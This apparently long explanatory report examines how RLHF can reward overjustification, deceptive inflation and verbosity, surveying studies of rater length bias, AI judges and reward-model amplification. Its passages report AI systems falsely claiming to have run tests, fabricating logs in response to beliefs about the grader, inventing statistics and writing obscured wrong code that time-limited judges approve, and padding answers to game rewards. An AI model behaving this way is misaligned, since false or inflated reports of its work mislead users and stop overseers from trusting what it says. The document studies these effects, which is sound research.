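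A long explanation can work the same way. A reader who can't verify a short answer may wonder whether it was a guess, and a page of reasoning makes a guess seem less likely. Whether raters actually favour longer answers has to be measured.

A line saying that all the tests passed takes almost no time to read, and it could replace a pile of tests if raters could trust it. But a language model can write that it ran the tests when it did not. If raters believe such summaries, a false one gets the same rating as a true one, and the problem becomes deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues do not cover this case, because they assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world and deliberately leave out agents that report on their own work.

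There is some evidence that training can make a model's false reports depend on what it believes will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, under different beliefs about what its grader rewards. In a task where the model could falsify a log, these beliefs affected how often it fabricated reports much more in the later version than in the earlier one.

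The argument does not predict too much testing when raters assume that unseen checks took place, because the agent then has little reason to carry them out, just as the trusting rater ended up without NumPy. Emmons and Filan discuss how hard it is for raters to find the right level of suspicion, since the agent's behaviour depends on it. Filan says that raters who think deception is 80% likely will get an agent that overjustifies, while raters who think it is 1% likely will get one that deceives them.

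Hidden burdens and overjustification also need different remedies. If raters had to maintain the code, they would see how much work fifteen tests add, but they might still want the tests as proof that the agent had been careful. Letting them run the fix against a private set of tests would remove much of that need, but it wouldn't make them notice the upkeep.

### When evidence is worth its cost

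Filan suggests in the interview that an agent that works hard to keep people informed sounds good. Emmons largely agrees, and would not call overjustification a new danger. He describes it as a trade-off between getting the task done and knowing that it was done, and says it can be seen as a tax on caution. He also sees something hopeful in it, because the same training gives an agent a reason to reveal its successes as well as to hide its failures.

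The NumPy example assumes that the log is not worth reading. That may be true for a rater who will never use the computer, but a user who is about to run a program that needs NumPy can use the log to decide whether to go ahead. If checking by hand would take ten minutes and skimming the log takes one, the log saves the user nine minutes. Showing it would then not be overjustification, which by definition requires a loss of true value. The same is true of tests that help a developer decide whether to merge a change.

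The loss also depends on the form of the evidence. In the example, verbose logging loses p × r compared with a default install, but r would be close to zero if a one-line confirmation replaced the long log. The loss is large only because the agent has to choose between a long log and no output. A coding agent usually has more options, such as keeping the one test that reproduces the bug and giving the command that runs the rest. Whether training favours a shorter option like this depends on whether raters find it convincing.

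Filan compares overjustification to costly signalling in economics, in which people prove a quality by taking on a burden that others would not accept. Emmons notes that the sender bears this burden in economics, whereas the human bears it in overjustification.

### Raters with too little time

A time limit can also keep a rater from seeing what matters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people with limited time. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

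For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

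They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. Approval rose after RLHF in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after RLHF |
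|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier. In the question task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. Wen and colleagues describe wrong programs that passed all of a judge's three to five tests.

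The question results have since drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first published in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code. They found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only the start of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

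Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may depend on the choice of model or prompt. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

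The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since real raters with limited time can't check a long article either. They said they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. A judge who can't see the passage is a fair stand-in for a rater with partial information. But Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything and only the rater has partial information. If the agent can't see the passage either, its failure to become more accurate is weak evidence about the effect of the raters' ignorance.

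The programming result is more relevant to coding agents, and the criticism weakens it less. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the training with these faults fixed, but they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect. However, the study had only ten judges, and the reward came from two easy tests rather than from learned preferences.

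Even if its results are fully accepted, the study is evidence only of deceptive inflation, because judges overrated wrong outputs. It did not measure overjustification, in which models show more genuine work than users need. To test for that, researchers could train two models on the same kind of task, one using ratings from people who can check the work independently and the other using ratings from people who cannot, and see whether the second model writes more tests.

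## Do human raters and AI judges prefer longer answers?

People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one. AI judges, language models that compare outputs in place of human raters, have often shown the same tendency more strongly. It is much harder to establish how much of this preference is a mistake, because longer answers often contain more, and most studies compare answers that differ in both length and content.

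When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said the model was often too verbose, partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly because of over-optimisation (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI published no figures with this statement, so it isn't clear how strong the preference was or how much each cause contributed.

### Summaries and chatbot votes

An earlier OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), had measured the effect of length. The researchers used hired raters' choices to train models to summarise Reddit posts, aiming for the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. To limit the influence of length, they used only posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The models still learned to write longer summaries than the posts' authors had, because raters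 preferred longer ones.

Stiennon and colleagues then estimated what raters would have chosen if the summaries had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices, which can be written as

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a − b + c · log(length of A / length of B))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two sources, such as a trained model and the human authors, and c is the effect of length. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero, so the predicted preference depends only on a − b.

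Controlling for length in this way reduced the raters' preference for the trained models' summaries over human-written summaries by about 5%. Raters still favoured the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length mattered more in the comparison with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, where it explained about a third of the advantage from training on ratings. Most of the improvement therefore remained after the adjustment, but 48 tokens is only two or three sentences, and raters who accept an extra sentence in a short summary might still object to answers that are pages long.

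In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS added length and three kinds of formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks models on Chatbot Arena. It measured length as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, as is common, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of the time. That advantage is modest in a single vote but can matter a lot for a model that always writes at length. When LMSYS controlled for length alone, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, while one version of GPT-4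 Turbo rose from 11th to 8th.

The regression also suggests that the apparent preference for formatting is partly a preference for length. Without length in the model, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included.

The effect of length barely changed over the following months. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and found a length coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. But the effect may not apply to every kind of task. In August 2025 the site, now called Arena, found that style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It went back to an unadjusted ranking for search while it studied the difference.

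The data company Scale AI found a similar preference in a setting closer to everyday use. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two replies to the same message, one from the model they are already using and one from another model. Users can pick either reply, call both good or call both bad. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

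These voters ask their own questions, so a preference for length cannot come only from hired raters who have no use for the text.

Even so, users' votes in a side-by-side comparison may not fully reflect the time long answers take, either. By the time they vote, they have already waited for both replies and read as much of each as they are going to, so choosing the shorter one doesn't save them any of that time. Someone who would be happier with brief answers in daily use could still vote for the long one.

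### Why a short answer can look worse

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that models may be verbose partly because developers tend to train them on one message at a time, not on the full conversation. A rater who sees a single message may find a clarifying question, or a short reply that invites a follow-up, less complete than a reply that covers every possibility. In a real conversation the short reply might work better, because the user could ask for what was missing.

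OpenAI's training of ChatGPT fits this account. OpenAI picked random messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. It listed verbosity among the model's limitations, and also noted that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should ideally have asked. Schulman's explanation would account for both faults, although neither he nor OpenAI reported testing it. One simple test would be to have people rate single replies and then rate the whole conversations that follow from them, to see whether short replies do better when people judge the whole conversation.

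Schulman also wondered whether preferences depend on how fast the text appears. Chatbots usually show each word as the model produces it. Someone who has to wait for the words will want the model to get to the point, while someone who gets the whole answer at once may not mind some boilerplate, because it is easy to skim. If raters see finished answers and users have to wait for them, raters will tolerate length that annoys users.

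Scale AI's results seem to count against Schulman's idea, but they don't test it properly. Its users watched the replies stream in and still favoured longer ones. They even favoured replies that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have seen the delay as a sign of deeper thought. The two replies streamed side by side, though, so anyone who wanted to read both had to wait for the slower one whichever they preferred. Scale AI also cautions that its analysis may leave out other differences between the replies. A proper test would have to show the same answers to two groups of people, streamed to one and displayed instantly to the other.

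Length can also make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Each participant saw 40 questions, multiple-choice or trivia depending on their group, along with the model's answer and an explanation.

The researchers kept the model's answer to each question fixed but varied the explanation, which opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model that wrote them, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, gave the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons.

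Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in the same answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. The evidence for a difference between short explanations and none was stronger, with a Bayes factor above 100.

The extra text in long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and there was moderate evidence of no effect.

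This is good evidence that a long explanation can make an answer seem less like a guess, which is a premise of the argument about overjustification. It is not direct evidence about preferences, though, because participants rated how likely an answer was to be right and never chose between two answers. Most of them also knew little about the multiple-choice topics. In the groups that saw GPT-3.5's answers, participants scored 51% with its help, about the same as its own 52%. Experts might instead use a long explanation to catch a mistake.

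Raters may even dislike brevity more than factual errors. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. According to a summary by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A factual error is harder to notice than a missing paragraph because the rater has to know the fact or look it up.

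### Useful detail or padding

People may simply want more detail. Schulman told Patel that people like bullet points and structured responses, and often like "the big info dumps that they get from the models". He thought it was unclear how much of the chatbots' style came from choices in training and how much from what people really want. In the PRISM dataset, more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones, which gives some support to the idea that people want the detail.

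When Stiennon and colleagues had raters score separate aspects of summary quality, summaries from models trained on ratings scored higher than the others on every aspect, especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. A summary with one more important fact will usually be a little longer, and a rater can reasonably prefer it.

An example from the same paper shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. When raters scored summaries of news articles, they gave an average of 6.23 out of 7 to the first three sentences of each article and 5.54 to the dataset's reference summaries. The three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the reference summaries, so length appeared to explain about four-fifths of the gap.

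Stiennon and colleagues then read some of the judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, a rater had preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary by at least three points. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases and included information that was not in the article in 10. Excluding these 20 cases would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, nearly as much as the length effect estimated by regression. Dropping the most lopsided cases would narrow the gap whatever its cause, but the researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable, which a regression on length alone could not have shown.

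More data of the same kind would not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the longer answer adds a useful fact in half of all pairs and only repeats itself in the other half. Raters with no length bias might choose the longer answer 70% of the time when it adds a fact and 50% of the time when it repeats itself. Raters who ignore the content and just like length might choose it 60% of the time in both cases. Both groups choose the longer answer 60% of the time overall, so a regression on length alone gives the same coefficient for each.

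Adjusting for length can therefore remove some of the credit a model deserves for being thorough, along with the credit it gets for padding. LMSYS acknowledges this weakness and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation can make the answer both longer and better. In 2024 it said it hoped to run randomised trials.

None of the main human studies measures a preference for padding or for detail on its own. To measure a preference for padding, researchers have to keep the information in an answer fixed and change only the number of words. They could take a short answer that raters accept as complete, add sentences that restate it, and see how often raters choose the padded version. To measure a preference for detail, they could compare answers of equal length that contain different amounts of relevant information.

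| Study | What determined the length | What else could differ | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The models and human authors, within a tight limit | Coverage, accuracy and wording | Which summary was better |
| LMSYS | The models | The whole content, with an adjustment for formatting | Which answer they preferred |
| Scale AI | The models | The whole content and the loading time | Which reply they preferred |
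| Steyvers and colleagues | The researchers' instructions to the model | The reasons given, but not the answer | How likely the answer was to be right |

Steyvers and colleagues come closest to testing length alone, because they set the length of the explanations themselves and kept the answer the same. But their long explanations gave reasons that the shorter ones left out, so the explanations differed in content as well as length.

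Even a perfect padding experiment would miss answers that do not repeat themselves but include information the user did not need, such as the overlong answer about the capital of France. To detect this, researchers have to measure how useful the extra text is to the person who asked, for instance by timing how long people take to finish a task with each version, or make raters aware of the time and effort that reading takes, as some experiments have done.

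### Judges with no reading time to lose

Many developers now use AI judges for some comparisons that human raters used to make, largely because AI judges cost less. For *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 for each GPT-4 comparison, compared with an estimated $0.75 for a human one.

Reading a long answer does not make an AI judge impatient. The developer pays for the tokens the judge reads, but that expense does not affect the verdict unless the judge's instructions mention it. If impatience limits how much human raters favour long answers, AI judges should favour them more than people do.

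The averages that Zhang and colleagues collected are consistent with this. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a baseline, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36%. However, the people and GPT-4 judged different answers to different prompts. In a third dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4's preferred answers were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 had first scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, whereas judges in the other datasets gave only an overall preference.

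Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's judgments of the same answers, but first they ran a simpler experiment. A small language model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a draw unless it picked the same answer both times. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers noted that this did not prove a bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

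They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which a person had marked one of two versions as better. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice much more often when the person had chosen the longer version. They summarised the difference as

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | human chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | human chose the longer)

A judge that disagrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

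These scores probably overstate the bias, because the measure treats every human choice as correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs and that people choose wrongly at random in 20% of pairs. People would then be wrong more often when they chose the shorter answer than when they chose the longer one. A perfect judge would disagree with 32% of their choices of the shorter answer and 12% of their choices of the longer one, so it would score 0.20 despite having no bias. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 chose longer answers in many cases where people did not, but they don't show how often GPT-4 was wrong.

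Saito and colleagues describe an earlier, cleaner test of padding, in which Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers written as lists by repeating items, then asked AI judges to compare them with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it less than 10% of the time. The repetition added no information, so the two weaker judges were clearly biased towards length. GPT-4 could recognise crude repetition, so when it preferred longer answers elsewhere, it may have been favouring text that at least looked informative.

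The preference also depended on the task. Saito and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4 favoured shorter summaries, mainly when it graded them one at a time.

AlpacaEval's developers tried to correct for their judge's preference. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what GPT-4 would have chosen if the model's answer and the baseline answer had been the same length. Their regression predicts GPT-4's choice roughly as

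P(model preferred to baseline) = sigmoid(model's strength + c · tanh(d/σ) + other terms)

where d is the difference in length and σ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off at large values, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline, further length makes little difference to the prediction. After fitting the regression, they set d to zero for every comparison and averaged the predicted preferences to get a corrected win rate.

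Correcting for GPT-4's length preference raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the benchmark harder to manipulate by changing how much a model writes. Because Arena's voters also favour longer answers, the closer match probably means that GPT-4 favoured them more strongly. Like the correction on Chatbot Arena, though, this one treats useful detail and padding alike. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues try to separate the two by splitting an AI judge's preference into a part for qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part for the amount of information in the answer, which does.

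All of these measurements used judges that are now old. Newer judges still differ from people in at least one way. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That figure measures self-preference rather than length bias, but the two could be hard to tell apart, because a judge that tends to write long answers and favours its own style would also appear to favour length.

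A biased judge does more harm when it provides the reward in training. The AI company MiniMax (2025) used generative reward models, which are language models that give their judgements as text, to train its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 on tasks such as creative writing and following instructions. For tasks without a single correct answer, the judge scored each output as worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. MiniMax found that these judges preferred longer outputs to concise ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

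MiniMax first tried to fix the judges before training began. It gave them training data with a wider range of lengths and quality, added examples designed to expose their weaknesses, and changed their architecture. The company reports, without giving figures, that these measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that earlier tests can only use outputs that already exist. During training, the policy keeps producing new outputs and shifts towards those the judge overrates.

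MiniMax watched for outputs that became longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, and recalibrated the judge during training whenever it found them. Growing length alone was not a reliable sign of trouble, because on competition maths problems the model's average output grew to more than 20,000 tokens while its accuracy on one test rose from 68% to 80%.

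## How reward models and reinforcement learning enlarge a small preference for length

When raters slightly prefer longer answers, a model trained on their choices can learn to write far longer ones. Singhal and colleagues traced this preference from the raters' choices to the reward model and then to the policy. In one of their datasets, raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, but the average answer from the policy trained on those comparisons grew from 100 tokens to 230.

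The experiment's main models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers used AI judges instead of people to compare the trained policies. But they measured the effect of length at every stage of the same training process, which helps to show where the growth comes from.

### A weak pattern in the choices and a strong one in the scores

The researchers used three public datasets. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. RLCD is a set of conversations in which a language model wrote both answers. The answer from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful reply, was labelled as rejected without anyone judging the pair.

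| Dataset | How often the longer answer was preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The researchers calculated the correlations by sampling eight answers to each prompt, correlating their lengths with their scores, and averaging the results over many prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others.

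The first and last columns measure different things, so they do not show a preference growing from 56% to 72%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of being chosen corresponds to a difference of only 0.23 points between the two answers' scores. The correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, but not how many points it rises. If a reward model learned a tiny preference for length and nothing else, the correlation could still be close to 1.

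A high correlation can therefore mean that the reward model has learned little apart from length. That seems to be roughly what happened with WebGPT, where always picking the longer answer would match the raters 55.7% of the time and the trained reward model matched them only 61.5% of the time. The RLCD reward model clearly learned more, because it was right 80% of the time, but its scores still followed length closely.

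### Easy comparisons and confident mistakes

To find out why reward models rely on length, Singhal and colleagues watched them learn. They trained each one for five passes through its data and recorded, for every comparison,

confidence = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

They averaged this over all passes except the first. A large positive value means the model scores the recorded choice well above the rejected answer, a value near zero means it scores the two about equally, and a large negative value means it scores the rejected answer well above the recorded choice.

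The reward models' confidence stayed near zero on most comparisons, so the models learned little from them. The researchers then grouped the comparisons by confidence and checked how often the longer answer had won in each group. When the model was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. In most of its confident mistakes, the model had picked the longer answer when the shorter one was preferred. This pattern was strongest in WebGPT.

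In an invented example, raters choose the longer answer in 557 of 1,000 comparisons. In the other 443, they choose the shorter one for good but varied reasons: one long answer gets a date wrong, another misreads the question, and a third gives dangerous advice. A reward model that can't recognise these faults finds no common pattern in the 443 comparisons. But it can detect length in all 1,000, and the longer answer wins slightly more than half the time, so the model learns to score longer answers higher.

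Singhal and colleagues suspected that a few easy comparisons had too much influence, so they trained new reward models only on comparisons that were difficult for the first ones. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell on all three, so easy comparisons are at most part of the explanation.

They also balanced the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. A general preference for length should then no longer help. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model was still right 61.9% of the time, so it had learned from something other than length. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the smaller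 amount of data.

On RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. One possible explanation, based on the earlier analysis, is that balancing makes longer answers win half the time overall, but they could still win most of the easy comparisons and lose most of the hard ones. A model that learns mainly from the easy comparisons would then still learn to prefer length.

### From higher scores to longer answers

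Singhal and colleagues next trained a policy on each reward model, with a KL penalty weight of 0.04. All three policies learned to write longer answers.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of the gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

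The gain at equal length, which the researchers call non-length reward gain, is the improvement that remains when the trained policy's answers are compared with earlier answers of similar length. They sorted all the answers by length into 20-token groups, found the rise in average reward within each group, and averaged those rises, giving more weight to groups with more answers.

Suppose 100-token answers score 1 and 200-token answers score 2. If training only teaches the policy to write 200 tokens every time, its average reward rises, but the gain at equal length is zero because a 200-token answer still scores 2. For WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

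One weakness of the measure is that it needs answers of similar length from before and after training, and WebGPT and Stack had few. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT policy's answers at 120 tokens. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The exact figure of 2% is not robust, but length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

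Second, like the regressions that adjust votes for length, the measure treats useful detail and padding alike.

Stack's results also depend on a limit of 256 tokens per answer. The trained policy's answers averaged right at that limit, so they would presumably have grown longer without it. Because the policy had little room to add words, it had to raise its reward mainly in other ways, which may be why Stack has the highest share of reward gain at equal length.

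The sample answers show both padding and improvement. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy gave a long paragraph on muscle control, the risk of injury, medical conditions and possible treatments. On a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and most of its answer explained why the other options were wrong.

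### A reward for length alone

If a learned reward works mainly through length, a reward for length alone should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is at the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It does not depend on the answer's content. AI judges then compared the resulting policies with the starting models on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's win rate, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

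| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

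The last row suggests that the judges did not prefer answers for their length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers had more words than the answers from the length-only policy, yet won only about half the time. Training for length must have changed more than the word count. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have had to reach the target length by adding description.

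These judges could detect almost no improvement from using learned reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, instead of a one-line formula. But the judges also preferred the longer answers for reasons other than length, so at least some of the added text may have been worth reading. People did not judge these answers, so it isn't clear whether they would have agreed.

### Why optimisation goes further than the raters did

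A reward model that slightly favours longer answers does not lead to a policy that writes slightly longer answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why with a theorem. They use it to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but it applies to any measurable feature of an answer, including its length. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

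average length after − average length before = Cov(length, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance (Cov) and the average on the right are over the starting model's answers to a prompt. Length grows if exp(r/β) tends to give longer answers more weight, and shrinks if it tends to give them less. When the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is approximately Cov(length, r)/β, so halving β doubles the growth.

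In this formula, the percentage of raters who chose the longer answer affects the result only through the scores, and β determines how far the policy moves in response to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between length and reward is 0.6. If they also follow a joint normal distribution, the average length after training is exactly 100 + 18/β tokens.

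| β | Average length after training | Starting model's answers at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.1 | 280 | 1 in a billion |

If raters compared answers from the starting model, they would have seen many answers of 118 tokens and almost none of 190. They might well have found 280 tokens tiresome, but they never had a chance to show it. The reward model has to extrapolate to these lengths. If it has learned that longer is better between 60 and 140 tokens, it may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where people would object. MiniMax's judges may have gone wrong in this way, since tests before training cannot cover answers that the policy has not yet produced.

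*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies respond to the size of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing β by 10. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies. If little else separates the answers and β is small, a consistent gap of only 0.23 points is enough to move the policy a long way.

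Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, but a similar rule applies along the way. According to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the change in any feature over a short stretch of training is roughly

η · Cov(feature, r)

where η grows with the learning rate and the number of steps and does not depend on β. The formula comes from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait.

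The comparison with biology also shows why answers can get longer even when length itself isn't rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same equation to track a trait that changes because it occurs alongside whatever training selects. If a reward model gives detailed answers higher scores, answers will get longer because detail takes words. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* gives formatting as an example, since a higher reward for formatting may also favour the longer answers that tend to contain it.

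In the normal example, the share of the reward gain that remains at equal length is 1 minus the square of the correlation. By that formula, the correlations Singhal and colleagues measured would give 48% for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 55% for RLCD, but the actual shares were 2%, 53% and 27%. The comparison is rough, because the real data may not be normal and the lengths before and after training barely overlapped on two of the datasets. Still, all three policies seem to have relied on length more than the correlations alone would predict. One plausible reason is that a policy can learn to keep writing on every prompt, whereas getting more facts right requires different knowledge each time.

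Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward enlarges the preference in the same way, without further training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method increases any feature that is more common among the highest-scoring answers, and that sampling more answers puts more weight on the extremes.

They stress that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. Singhal and colleagues ran an extra experiment that supports this for length. They trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Reinforcement learning on that reward did not make the answers longer. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's verbosity on both its trainers' preferences and over-optimisation, which may therefore be two stages of one process.

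### What happened when the researchers intervened

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop the growth in length at several points, which also helped show where it came from. Four of their changes affected only reinforcement learning: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, ignoring answers above a certain length, and subtracting a penalty for length.

These changes usually reduced the growth, but answers in every successful run were still longer than the starting model's. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, and ignoring long answers failed on Stack and RLCD, because the reward did not rise during training. The researchers see these failures as further evidence that the policies depended on length, although a more carefully tuned penalty might have succeeded.

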